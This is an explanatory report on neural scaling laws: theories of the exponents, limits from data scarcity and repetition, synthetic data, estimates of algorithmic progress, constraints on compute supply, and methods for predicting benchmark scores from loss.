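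If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, the loss falls with model size at this rate too. It falls more slowly with data, because later skills are rarer and take more text to learn. If the model needs 1,000 examples to learn a skill, the tenth skill takes about 77,000 tokens and the thousandth about 39 million. Learning 100 times as many skills therefore takes about 500 times as much data. In general, a size exponent of α gives a data exponent of α/(α + 1), which is 0.26 here.

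Michaud and colleagues built an artificial task with this structure. It had 500 puzzles, whose frequencies followed a power law. In each puzzle, the network had to tell whether the sum of three particular bits in a string was odd or even. Networks learned the individual puzzles abruptly, roughly in order of frequency, while the average loss fell smoothly. The theory was less accurate about the number of training steps. It predicted an exponent of 0.29, but the measured exponent was 0.45, because the networks learned rare puzzles faster than expected. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) also finds that the theory predicts the exponent for model size well but usually underestimates the one for training steps.

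The evidence from real language is weaker. Michaud and colleagues measured the loss on individual tokens in Pythia, a family of open models trained on the same text. On some tokens the loss dropped abruptly at one model size, but on most it fell at several sizes. This could mean that most tokens depend on several skills, or that learning is gradual.

They also grouped 10,000 tokens by how the smallest model's parameters would change to predict each one better, assuming that similar changes indicate a shared skill. Group size fell with rank as a power law with an exponent of −1.24. The theory predicted −1.08, but the method has an uncertainty of at least 0.2, so the result is compatible with the theory but is not a strong test of it.

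The published exponents for language don't clearly support the theory either. Given Hoffmann's original size exponent of 0.339, the theory predicts a data exponent of 0.25, not far from the published 0.285. Given Besiroglu's corrected size exponent, it predicts 0.26, well below the corrected data exponent of 0.366.

### The statistics of language

In *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the Statistics of Natural Language*, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues calculate the data exponent from two properties of the text. The first is how quickly the next token becomes more predictable with more preceding text. Given n earlier tokens, the uncertainty about the next one exceeds its minimum by an amount that falls as n^(−γ). The second is how quickly the statistical link between two tokens weakens with distance. For tokens n apart, it falls as n^(−c).

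A model can use a link only if its training data contain enough examples to distinguish it from chance. In a sample of D tokens, random variation is about D^(−1/2). Links are therefore detectable up to the distance at which n^(−c) equals D^(−1/2), which is n = D^(1/(2c)). If the model quickly learns to use everything within that distance, its reducible loss is the uncertainty that remains there:

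n^(−γ) = D^(−γ/(2c)).

The data exponent is therefore γ/(2c), with nothing left to fit to the loss curve. Cagnetta and colleagues calculated it for TinyStories, a collection of simple AI-written stories, and for the Wikipedia articles in WikiText:

| | TinyStories | WikiText |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in uncertainty with context, γ | 0.325 ± 0.003 | 0.265 ± 0.016 |
| Fall in correlation with distance, c | 0.88 ± 0.06 | 0.94 ± 0.16 |
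| Predicted data exponent, γ/(2c) | 0.185 ± 0.013 | 0.141 ± 0.025 |

They got c by counting pairs of tokens. There are far too many possible contexts to get γ by counting, so they estimated it from the losses of trained models at different context lengths. Several types of model gave consistent values, which suggests that γ is a property of the text rather than of the model.

The researchers then trained GPT-2-style and LLaMA-style models on growing amounts of text. The measured exponents agreed with the predictions within their uncertainty over most of the range. The theory also predicts how the loss at each context length depends on the amount of data, which is a harder test than matching a single slope. When the researchers rescaled the curves for different context lengths using γ and c, the curves fell almost on top of one another.

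On TinyStories, ten times the data lets a model use links about 3.7 times as far back, which lowers the predicted loss by 35%. Even with the most data, the usable distance in these experiments was only a few tens of tokens. Nobody has tested the theory on trillions of tokens and contexts of 100,000 tokens or more. Its exponents are also hard to compare with Hoffmann's, because the researchers fitted γ to the whole loss without subtracting a floor, and leaving the floor in makes a fitted exponent smaller.

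### Power laws from random data

Barkeshli and colleagues tested whether the data need to contain a power law. They built a random network of about 8,000 points and 50,000 connections and generated sequences by stepping from each point to a randomly chosen neighbour. Each point was a token, and all tokens were about equally common. Neither the token frequencies nor the probabilities of moving between tokens followed a power law. To predict the next token, a model only had to learn which points were connected.

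The loss of small Transformers fell as a power law, with an exponent of about 1.03 for model size and 0.75 for data. The best exponential curve had about 7 times the power law's error for model size and 24 times its error for data. This is stronger evidence against an exponential than for a power law, since other curves might fit just as well.

Sampling error explains part of the result. A program that estimated each probability by counting would have a reducible loss proportional to 1/D, because this error shrinks as the sample grows. Bahri and colleagues had already derived an exponent of 1 for models with far more data than parameters, whatever the data look like. But counting doesn't explain an exponent of 0.75, or why loss falls as a power law in model size.

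Barkeshli and colleagues then made the data gradually more like language. They started with sequences in which each token depended only on the one before, with probabilities taken from real web text. Next they used text generated by one-layer and then two-layer Transformers, and finally the web text itself. The exponent for model size was 0.98 on the first sequences, 0.55 on the one-layer text and 0.50 on the two-layer text. On the web text it was between 0.35 and 0.50, depending on the training set-up. The data exponent changed much less, staying around 0.5. So a power law can appear even when the data doesn't contain one, but the data can still affect how steep it is.

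### Width, depth and training time

Yizhou Liu of MIT attributes the power laws mainly to the design of the networks. Liu, in *Neural Scaling Laws Trilogy*, combines three papers into one formula:

L = E + a/m + b/ℓ + c/τ^(1/3).

Here m is the model's width (how many numbers it uses to represent each token at each layer), ℓ is the number of layers, and τ is training time, counted in steps weighted by the learning rate. E is the irreducible loss, and a, b and c are fitted constants.

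The width term comes from superposition, in which a model represents far more features than it has dimensions, so their directions overlap and interfere with one another. In a space of m dimensions, the squared overlap between two random directions averages 1/m, and the loss from this interference also falls as 1/m.

The depth term comes from averaging across layers. Liu and colleagues found that most layers make similar small corrections instead of building something new on the previous layer. If the layers' errors are independent, averaging over ℓ layers makes the squared error proportional to 1/ℓ.

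The time term comes from the softmax, the function that turns a model's raw scores into probabilities. To predict one token with near certainty, the model needs large differences between scores. Let s be the typical size of the scores. When s is large, most of the remaining loss comes from cases where the two best candidates are nearly tied. The share of such cases is proportional to 1/s, and so is the loss. The slope of the loss is then proportional to 1/s², so training raises s more and more slowly. As a result, s grows as τ^(1/3) and the loss falls as τ^(−1/3).

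The formula predicts exponents close to those in Hoffmann's law. A model of width m and depth ℓ has roughly N = 12m²ℓ parameters. If width and depth grow in proportion, each grows as N^(1/3), and their part of the loss falls as N^(−1/3). In a single pass through the data, training time is roughly proportional to D, so its part of the loss falls as D^(−1/3). Besiroglu's corrected exponents for Hoffmann's law are 0.348 for N and 0.366 for D. With the best split of compute between size and data, the reducible loss falls as C^(−1/6), so ten times the compute reduces it by 32%.

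Liu also fitted the formula to about 200 of Hoffmann's runs with the exponents left free:

| | Predicted exponent | Fitted exponent |
|---|---|---|
| Width | 1 | 0.98 ± 0.08 |
| Depth | 1 | 1.2 ± 0.3 |
| Data | 0.33 | 0.30 ± 0.01 |

The data exponent is about three standard errors too low. Liu attributes this to training time being only roughly proportional to data in these runs. The Pythia models, where training time is known, gave values close to a third. But Liu set out to explain Hoffmann's exponents, so matching them is weaker evidence than correctly predicting new results would be.

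The formula also adds its terms as if they were independent, but Videau and colleagues found that size and data interact. Liu expects such interactions to matter less as models grow.

The original work considered only the softmax at the model's output as the source of the time term. Transformers also use a softmax in attention, the mechanism that selects information from earlier tokens. In *Emergent One-Third Scaling Law as Attention Tries to Concentrate*, Liu, Kangaslahti and Gore (2026) found that scores in some of Pythia's attention heads grew at close to the predicted rate, while scores at the output did not. They now think attention is the more likely cause.

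### Telling the explanations apart

The explanations differ most clearly on whether the exponent depends on the data. Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, argue that the exponent is fixed in current language models and that data affect only the constants in front. Formulas with exponents fixed at 1/3 fit Hoffmann's runs and the Farseer project's runs well. The explanations based on surfaces, skills and language statistics all predict that the exponent depends on the data.

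In Barkeshli's experiments, the exponent for model size fell by almost half when only the data changed, which is evidence against a fixed exponent. However, those networks were small, and Liu and Gore expect their law to hold only for large, well-trained models. The comparison of TinyStories and WikiText can't show whether the exponent is fixed, because the two predicted exponents differ by only about one and a half times their combined uncertainty. A better test would be to train large models of the same design on texts with very different statistics and include a floor in every fit.

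Both sides could be right under different conditions. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) studied a small model that could either give the most common features their own directions or represent all features in overlapping directions. In the first case, the loss followed the frequencies of the features, much as in Michaud's theory. In the second, it fell as 1/m for a wide range of frequencies. Four families of open language models behaved like the second case. However, *Exact Scaling Laws for a Random-Features Bigram Model* (Enoch and Dohmatob, 2026) solved a simple model in which limited width produces a scaling law that depends on word frequencies, and its predictions closely matched experiments on two collections of real text.

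The explanations also differ on when the power law should end:

| Explanation | What sets the exponent | What would end or bend the power law |
|---|---|---|
| Finer resolution | Number of dimensions in the data | Reaching the irreducible loss, or having to learn features that add dimensions |
| Many small skills | How quickly skills become rarer | Running out of skills, or a change in how their frequencies fall |
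| Statistics of language | Fall in uncertainty and correlation with distance | Usable context reaching the model's maximum |
| Random data | Unknown | No prediction |
| Width, depth and time | Network design and the predictability of the next token | No end at any finite scale, only a gradual approach to the floor |

Sharma and Kaplan's theory can also explain why the power laws hold over such a wide range of model sizes. With 12 dimensions, halving the width of the cells takes 4,096 times as many parameters, so even a modest improvement in resolution requires a model several orders of magnitude larger. The language-statistics theory implies an earlier bend in the curve for WikiText, where correlations start to fall at a different rate beyond about 32 tokens. The exponent should change once a model has enough data to use correlations at that distance.

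No theory yet predicts which ability appears at which loss. Michaud's comes closest, because it implies that researchers could forecast a skill if they knew how often it helps to predict the training text. But nobody has a list of skills and their frequencies for a large model, and Michaud's team looked for skills in a model with only 19 million parameters outside its embedding table. Theories that predict only the average loss also can't distinguish between models with the same loss but different strengths. Liu suggests that a wider model might be better at recalling facts and a deeper one at reasoning.

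## What bends or shifts the curve: scarce data, better data and better algorithms

A fitted scaling law describes one combination of network design, training method and kind of text, and it assumes that developers can get more of every input. If they run short of an input, the curve of loss against compute flattens early. Improving the design, method or text shifts the whole curve, so the same compute produces a better model.

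Besiroglu's refit of Hoffmann's formula can show what a bend looks like. Suppose a developer has 5.34 trillion tokens, the best amount for 10²⁵ FLOP, and can't get any more. All further compute goes into larger models:

| Training compute | Reducible loss with unlimited text | Reducible loss with 5.34 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 0.095 | 0.095 |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 0.063 | 0.068 |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 0.042 | 0.056 |
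| 10²⁸ FLOP | 0.028 | 0.050 |

The data shortage hardly matters for the first tenfold increase in compute. The third reduces the reducible loss by only 10% instead of 34%, because the loss from limited data stays at 0.046 however large the model is. The obvious remedy is to train on the same text more than once. Each full pass through the data is called an epoch.

### What a repeated token is worth

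Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained more than 400 models with 10 million to 9 billion parameters, some of them for as many as 1,500 epochs. They kept Hoffmann's formula but replaced the number of tokens, D, with a smaller number of effective tokens:

D′ = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*)).

U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of repetitions after the first pass, and R* is a fitted constant of about 15. Each repetition is worth slightly less than the one before, and all of them together can never be worth more than 15 fresh datasets of the same size. For a trillion unique tokens, the formula gives:

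| Epochs | Tokens processed | Effective tokens | Average value of a repeated token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 trillion | 1.97 trillion | 0.97 |
| 4 | 4 trillion | 3.7 trillion | 0.91 |
| 16 | 16 trillion | 10.5 trillion | 0.63 |
| 40 | 40 trillion | 14.9 trillion | 0.36 |

Repeating training data a few times works almost as well as using new data. A model with 8.7 billion parameters trained four times on 44 billion tokens ended with a loss only 0.5% higher than one trained once on 178 billion tokens.

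Muennighoff and colleagues applied a similar discount to parameters beyond the best number for the unique data, and found that extra parameters lose value faster than extra epochs do. A developer short of text should therefore put somewhat more of any new compute into epochs than into size. They tested this with 25 billion unique tokens and 9.3 × 10²¹ FLOP. The model sized by their law had 27% fewer parameters than the one sized by Hoffmann's law, and reached a lower loss.

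Their formula can't describe the harm that too much repetition does. A model that reads the same text too often starts to memorise it and gets worse at predicting new text, which is called overfitting. When one model was trained for 44 epochs, its loss rose partway through training, but the formula can only show loss levelling off.

Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, measured the value of repetition more directly. For each model size, they trained models once on varying amounts of fresh text. They could then look up how much fresh text would have given the same loss as a repeated run. In models with 23 to 361 million parameters, a token in the second epoch was worth between 0.87 and 1.02 of a fresh one. The average value of repeated tokens fell to one half after about

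2.7 × (D/N)^0.24

epochs, where D includes the repetitions. That is five or six epochs at 20 tokens per parameter and about ten at 300. Muennighoff's formula doesn't reach the same point until about 25 epochs. One likely reason is that Muennighoff and colleagues left most of the runs that overfitted out of their fit.

The cost of repetition also followed a simple rule. Compared with the same amount of fresh text, repetition raised the loss by

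0.0203 × z^1.07 bits per byte, where z = R × N/U.

A model with 300 million parameters trained for four epochs on 1.5 billion unique tokens has a z of 0.6, and repetition raises its loss by about 0.012 bits per byte. With only 0.5 billion unique tokens, the increase is 0.038. Because z grows with N, larger models tolerate fewer epochs on the same corpus. Chai and Xiong found that the best number of epochs fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to 4 for one with 2 billion. When they enlarged the corpus along with the model, the best number barely changed.

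About a quarter of the runs that repeated data and could be checked ended with a higher loss than a single pass over the same text. For a corpus of 0.5 billion tokens, the fitted curve has its lowest loss at 164 million parameters and 5.3 epochs. Beyond that point, using a larger model or training for more epochs raises the loss. Repeating one part of the corpus several times before moving on to the next also raised the loss, by as much as 0.46 bits per byte, even though the number of repetitions was the same.

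### Using more compute on the same text

Chai and Xiong used a single training recipe, so the point where their curve turns upward may depend as much on the recipe as on the text. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) looked for the best model that a fixed amount of text can produce with unlimited compute. They used 200 million tokens of web text. With a standard recipe, more epochs and more parameters both led to overfitting, and a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million.

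The remedy was much stronger weight decay, a setting that pulls every parameter slightly toward zero at each training step and so makes memorising harder. Developers usually set it to 0.1. For the largest models, the best value was 3.2, about 30 times as high. With weight decay, learning rate and epochs tuned for each size, larger models were always better, and the loss followed

L = 0.05/N^1.02 + 3.43,

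with N in billions. The constant 3.43 is not the irreducible loss of the text. It is the estimated loss of an infinitely large model trained this way on only 200 million tokens.

Kim and colleagues lowered it further with ensembles. They trained several models separately on the same text and averaged the models' scores for each possible next token. The models make partly different mistakes, and averaging removes some of them.

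| Recipe for 200 million tokens | Estimated lowest loss |
|---|---|
| Standard, with the best size and number of epochs | 3.75 |
| Strong weight decay, unlimited size | 3.43 |
| Unlimited number of models with 300 million parameters | 3.27 |
| Unlimited number of models of unlimited size | 3.17 |

The standard recipe would need 5.17 times as much text to reach a loss of 3.17. That estimate relies on two extrapolations to infinity. The best ensemble the researchers actually trained, made of five 1.4-billion-parameter models, performed as well as the standard recipe would with 3.75 times as much text.

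The same methods helped at up to 1.6 billion tokens, and the fitted curves suggest that the advantage would stay about the same with more data. But this is a long extrapolation, since Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, 75,000 times the 200 million in the main test. In a test closer to practical use, Kim and colleagues continued the training of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text. An ensemble of eight such models averaged 40.6% on three sets of math problems, compared with 39.2% for one model trained on the full 73 billion tokens.

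Compute can therefore replace some of the missing text, but the amount required is large. An ensemble of eight models takes eight times as much compute to train and to run as one of its members.

### How much text there is

Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Will we run out of data?*, estimated the stock of public human-written text at about 300 trillion tokens, after adjusting for quality and for the possibility of training on the same text more than once. Epoch AI, which published the study, gives a 90% confidence interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. Villalobos and colleagues expected developers to be using the whole stock sometime between 2026 and 2032. New text will not delay this by much. Kim and colleagues cite estimates that each year the supply of web text grows by 3% while pretraining compute grows fourfold.

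When developers will run out of text depends heavily on how many tokens they use per parameter. At 20 tokens per parameter, 300 trillion tokens are enough to train a model with 15 trillion parameters, using 2.7 × 10²⁸ FLOP. That is about 50 times Epoch AI's estimate of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP for xAI's Grok 4, which it lists as the largest known training run. At the small Llama 3 model's 1,900 tokens per parameter, the same text is enough for only 158 billion parameters and 2.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Developers who train small models for longer to make them cheaper to run will run short of text much sooner.

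Developers can also use material other than public prose. Muennighoff and colleagues mixed Python code into English training text and found that this could help as much as doubling the amount of text, even on tasks that involved only natural language.

### Synthetic data

Developers can also train models on synthetic data, which is text written by other models. The supply is unlimited, but training on it can degrade a model, a problem called model collapse. Part of the reason is that rare facts get lost. Suppose one sentence in 1,000 mentions a fact, and a model that has learned to mention it at the same rate writes 1,000 sentences to train its successor. There is a 37% chance that none of them mentions the fact. If none does, the successor can't learn it or pass it on, so each generation of models knows less about unusual things than the one before.

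Keeping the original text in the training data prevents that particular loss. Kim and colleagues trained a model with 300 million parameters on their 200 million tokens, had it generate more text, and trained a new model of the same size on the real and generated text together. The new model was clearly better than the first, with a loss of about 3.43, which strong weight decay alone could reach only with an infinitely large model. When an ensemble of eight such models generated the synthetic text, the new model reached 3.36, close to the ensemble's 3.32 and well below the 3.57 of the best single model trained only on real text. It also took an eighth as much compute to run as the ensemble.

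Kim and colleagues point to a theory that could explain how a model learns more from its teacher's text than the teacher knew. In this theory, the new model in effect combines what the teacher learned with what it learns itself from a different random start, much like a small ensemble. If this is right, the synthetic text helps the model learn more from the real text but doesn't add facts that the real text lacked.

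Synthetic text from a stronger model is different, because the stronger model may have learned from far more data. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho gives the example of DistilBERT, a small model that kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities using about 3% of the training compute. This helps developers who are catching up more than those in the lead, who have no stronger model to learn from.

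The evidence that synthetic data can replace fresh text is encouraging but narrow. Kim's experiments used very small datasets and only one round of generated text, so they don't show what happens over many rounds, or when developers can no longer tell which web pages are synthetic.

### Measuring a better recipe

Researchers usually measure an improved training recipe by how much compute it saves. If an old recipe needs 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP to reach a given level of performance and a new one needs 10²⁰, the compute efficiency gain is threefold. Multiplying the compute a developer actually used with the new recipe by this factor gives the "effective compute", the amount the old recipe would have needed to match the new one's result.

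The gain can vary with scale, and it grows with compute if a new recipe gives a steeper curve. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, as Ho describes it, compares Transformers with LSTMs, an older type of network. The Transformer needed 6.3 times less compute at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times less at 3 × 10¹⁶. The combined gain from this and later changes is more than 20,000-fold when extrapolated to 10²³ FLOP. Most of it comes from two changes, the switch to Transformers and the move from Kaplan's split between size and data to Hoffmann's. The extrapolation covers about five orders of magnitude, so the total is very uncertain. But it shows that developers can get larger efficiency gains from an old idea by using more compute.

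Newer models usually use more compute and also have better data and algorithms. A trend line through famous models over time therefore overstates the effect of compute, unless the chart corrects for these other improvements.

### Better data or better models

These gains are usually called "algorithmic progress", which may be misleading. Beren Millidge argued in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that most of them come from better training data, although newer optimizers and network designs were starting to contribute more. Patel and Han tested this in September 2026 by separating the effects of better data and better algorithms.

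For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose a published model recipe and a public dataset. The recipes ran from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, with improved optimizers, activation functions and ways of representing word order. The datasets ran from OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had upvoted, to UltraFineWeb, a much larger collection filtered for quality by a trained classifier. They then combined recipes and datasets from different years, such as the 2019 recipe with the 2025 data.

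They trained models at five compute budgets, from 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ FLOP, and used held-out loss to find the best model size for each combination. Every run used the same tokenizer. They compared the finished models on OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy benchmarks made up mostly of multiple-choice questions. The efficiency gain was the factor by which a newer recipe or dataset reduced the compute needed to reach a given OLMES score.

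At 10¹⁹ FLOP, better data improved compute efficiency 12.0-fold between 2019 and 2025, and better models improved it 3.7-fold. Patel and Han describe the two gains as mostly independent, because the sum of a data effect and a model-recipe effect explained 88% of the variation in scores. If the gains were independent in terms of compute, they would multiply to 44-fold. But measured together, the gain was 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over the six years, so a developer who adopted both would save much less compute than you would expect from multiplying the separate gains.

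The choice of benchmark also matters. The Pile, a varied collection that includes patents, legal opinions and computer code, did worse than the older OpenWebText. Patel and Han think this is because much of its content helps little with English multiple-choice questions. A benchmark of programming or legal reasoning might rank the datasets differently.

The experiment's largest limitation is its small scale. Grok 4's training used about 50 million times as much compute as the largest runs. By Besiroglu's constants, the best model for 10¹⁹ FLOP has about 260 million parameters and trains on 6.4 billion tokens, so even the smallest dataset would have been enough to train it without repeating any text. The experiment could therefore show the benefit of cleaner text but not of having more of it.

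Data quality may also matter less for large models. Patel and Han suggest that a small model has little capacity to spare for poor text, while a large one can learn from the good parts of a messy collection. Strict filtering also leaves less text, so a developer with a very large budget would have to train on the same text many times. For the largest models, a bigger and somewhat dirtier dataset may be better.

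Small experiments miss much of the benefit of newer model designs, many of which keep large training runs stable, handle longer texts or spread the work over more chips. An older design works without these improvements at 10¹⁹ FLOP, so they save little compute at that scale, but training at 10²⁶ FLOP might fail altogether without them.

### How fast recipes improve

Other estimates are mostly higher. Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, puts progress from algorithms, with data and model size held fixed, at about 1.6-fold a year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates about threefold a year from the falling price of running open models, after removing the effect of cheaper hardware. At the high end, MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* bases its estimate on the least compute any model has needed to reach a given score. Ho's best guess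 for Epoch AI is tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50.

| Estimate | What it covers | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | Model recipes, at 10¹⁹ FLOP | 1.24-fold |
| Patel and Han | Training data, at 10¹⁹ FLOP | 1.51-fold |
| Patel and Han | Both together, at 10¹⁹ FLOP | 1.57-fold |
| Gundlach | Algorithms, with data and size fixed | 1.6-fold |
| *The Price of Progress* | Efficiency of running open models | 3-fold |
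| Epoch AI | All training, including the stages after pretraining | 10-fold |
| MIRI | Catching up with an existing capability | 60-fold |

Much of this range arises because the estimates measure different things. Ho's guess includes reinforcement learning, which Patel and Han left out. A developer who is catching up can train on a stronger model's answers, which may explain part of MIRI's high number. Developers can also tune models to do well on the benchmarks these estimates rely on, which makes progress look faster than it is.

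Ho doubts that new algorithms alone could explain tenfold progress a year. That rate would mean a millionfold gain between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released almost six years later, yet the two models have fairly similar designs. Better data and changes that help more at larger scale could explain some of the remaining progress, but Ho isn't sure they explain all of it. The evidence seems to support an improvement of several times a year, but not a more precise number.

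### Limits on buying compute

A scaling law relates loss to compute, so slower yearly progress doesn't show that the law has failed. The law would fail if a developer trained a model with more compute, used it well and had enough fresh text, but the loss still ended up above the curve. If nobody can buy more compute, there is no new result to compare with the curve.

AI companies may use less training compute even when larger models would still perform better. OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* gives two reasons for the pause in pretraining scale. AI companies had run out of chips, and they had found more efficient ways to turn compute into performance.

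How fast loss falls depends heavily on how fast compute grows. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Under the refitted formula, that growth lowers the reducible loss by about 25% a year. The world's newly added AI computing capacity has grown more slowly since 2024, by about 2.5-fold a year according to Epoch AI. If growth in training compute slowed to that rate, the reducible loss would fall by only 15% a year, even with the same scaling law.

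The leading labs' computing capacity can grow faster than the world's total for a while if they take a larger share of the chips. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used only 20–30% of the world's AI compute in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* forecasts that the capacity of OpenAI and Anthropic will grow about fourfold in 2026. If three labs with a quarter of the total grew fourfold a year while the total grew 2.5-fold a year, they would be using all of it after about three years.

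Training compute has also grown because training runs have become longer, by a factor of about 1.4 a year. Epoch AI estimates that runs of more than about nine months are not worthwhile, because developers do better to wait for improved chips and methods. Leading labs should reach that limit around 2027. Once runs stop getting longer, growth in training compute would slow from fivefold a year to about 3.6-fold, unless labs add chips faster.

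Power limits have not yet stopped data centers from expanding. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for power capacity at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. It also reports that the record for computing capacity has doubled every seven months, which is faster because newer chips do more work with the same power. Meta's Hyperion site should have the equivalent of 3.7 million Nvidia H100 chips by January 2028, compared with about 760,000 at the largest site in May 2026. But Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* notes that sites of more than a gigawatt usually take several years to build, and that a major upgrade to a chip factory takes about two. Companies must therefore commit money long before they know how much compute they will need.

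Chips are currently the tighter limit. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that demand still exceeds supply. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced AI chips, planned to spend up to $56 billion on new capacity in 2026, but Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch* reports that customers were still asking for more. The Economist's *The supply-chain crunch taking a byte out of AI* reports that the three large makers of high-bandwidth memory had sold most of their supply for the year by spring. Training also competes for chips with running finished models for users. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) found that demand for tokens was growing much faster than the capacity to produce them.

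The cost is rising quickly too. Anthropic paid almost $10 billion for compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, and Epoch AI estimates that the company's compute spending is growing fourfold a year. Two more years at that rate would raise it from about $40 billion a year to $640 billion. In June, Epoch AI projected that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. But in an August study of Anthropic, it concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle.

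Forecasts of when growth will slow differ by a few years. Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) forecast a slowdown by around 2029, because of limited investment or chip production. AI chips already took up about 15% of factory capacity, so their production could double fewer than three times before the industry would need more factories. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* concluded that compute, data, power and investment could all keep growing until 2030, though a change in investor sentiment, strict regulation or a shortage of chips or energy could interrupt that growth.

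Better training recipes could make up for slower growth in compute. If compute grew 2.5-fold a year and training efficiency tripled each year, effective compute would grow 7.5-fold a year, faster than actual training compute has grown since 2020. But if the largest efficiency gains appear only at larger scale, as the comparison of Transformers with LSTMs suggests, recipes would also improve more slowly during a chip shortage.

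## From lower loss to correct answers

Raising training compute from 10²⁴ to 10²⁵ FLOP lowers the loss from 1.960 to 1.912, according to the refitted formula. A developer needs a second formula, which converts loss into a score, to predict how many more exam questions the larger model will answer correctly. Such formulas can work well for averages over many tasks and for models only somewhat larger than those already trained, but they often fail for single tasks.

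### Predicting scores in two steps

The usual method fits a power law with a floor to the losses of small models and extrapolates it to the loss L of a large one. An S-shaped curve then converts that loss into accuracy:

accuracy = b + a / (1 + e^(k(L − L₀))).

Here b is the score from guessing, b + a is the highest possible score, L₀ is the loss halfway between them, and k sets how steep the curve is. Researchers fit all four constants to the small models' scores. Take an invented test with four options per question, a top score of 95%, L₀ = 2.0 and k = 20:

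| Loss | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 2.2 | 26% |
| 2.1 | 33% |
| 2.0 | 60% |
| 1.9 | 87% |
| 1.8 | 94% |

The same drop of 0.1 in loss adds 7 points of accuracy at either end of the curve and 27 in the middle. Errors in the loss also matter more in the middle. An error of 0.02 nats, about as much as Kaplan's losses varied with the random starting point, shifts the predicted accuracy by 7 points at a loss of 2.0 but by less than one point at 2.2. If all the small models have losses above 2.2, their scores are close to guessing and are almost no help in estimating where the steep part begins.

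Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Scale Reliably with Over-Training and on Downstream Tasks*, used a simpler curve for the second step:

error = ε − k × e^(−γL).

"Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks" fits a curve in which each further drop in loss removes more errors than the last, as in the lower half of an S-curve. The researchers trained 104 models with 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters on three text collections. From six small models, they predicted the average error on 17 tasks for a model with 6.9 billion parameters trained on 138 billion tokens, which took about 20 times as much compute as the six together. Depending on the text collection, the prediction was off by 0.05%, 0.14% or 2.94% of the true value. Predicting the loss took less compute. For a model with 1.4 billion parameters trained on 900 billion tokens, they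 came within 0.7% using a three-hundredth of the compute needed to train it.

Predictions for single tasks were much less accurate than the prediction for the average. On HellaSwag, in which the model picks the most likely continuation of an everyday scene, the predicted error rate was off by 26% to 82%. The prediction for the average also depended heavily on the largest of the six small models, which used almost nine-tenths of their total compute. Without that model, the error of the best prediction rose from 0.05% to 10.6%. Gadre and colleagues also chose the 17 tasks from a set of 46 because a model with 154 million parameters beat guessing on them by at least 10 points, so these tasks were already on the steep part of the curve.

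### Skipping the loss

OpenAI left out the loss when it forecast GPT-4's coding ability. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes a power law that runs straight from training compute C to the pass rate on HumanEval, a test of writing Python functions:

average of −log(pass rate) = α / C^k.

The logarithm makes early progress visible, because improving from one success in 1,000 attempts to one in 100 counts as much as improving from one in ten to success every time. OpenAI fitted the curve to models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute and recorded its predictions before the training run ended. It left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The prediction it published, for the third-easiest group, was very accurate. OpenAI reported that its predictions for the other groups were almost as accurate, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted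 on the easiest problems.

The method works only on problems that small models solve at least occasionally, because nobody can estimate a pass rate from attempts that all fail. So it cannot cover problems that only a much larger model can solve, and those matter most to someone worried about new capabilities.

Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, applied almost the same formula to whole benchmarks at Apple:

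−log Q = A / C^α.

Q is accuracy, rescaled for multiple-choice tests so that guessing counts as 0 and a perfect score as 1. The formula also produces an S-shaped curve. If α is 0.2, successive tenfold increases in compute raise Q from 2.6% to 10%, 23%, 40%, 56% and 69%.

They trained 130 models, with up to 17 billion parameters and 350 billion tokens, and tested them on 12 benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code. They fitted each method to runs of up to 6 × 10²¹ FLOP and predicted the scores of runs with up to 6.7 times as much compute:

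| Method | Average error in percentage points | Average relative error |
|---|---|---|
| Direct, power law | 1.5 | 2.0% |
| Direct, more flexible curve with one bend | 2.0 | 2.7% |
| Two steps, straight line from loss to accuracy | 4.4 | 6.7% |
| Two steps, S-curve from loss to accuracy | 4.7 | 6.4% |

In a separate breakdown by benchmark, the power law's average error is somewhat larger, at 2.0 points. Its errors range from 0.5 points on SciQ (science questions) to 5.6 on GSM8K (grade-school math problems). Krajewski and colleagues say the two-step method's errors are larger because the second step amplifies any mistake in the first. On one science benchmark, the two-step S-curve fitted the small models better than the direct curve with a bend, but predicted larger models' results less accurately.

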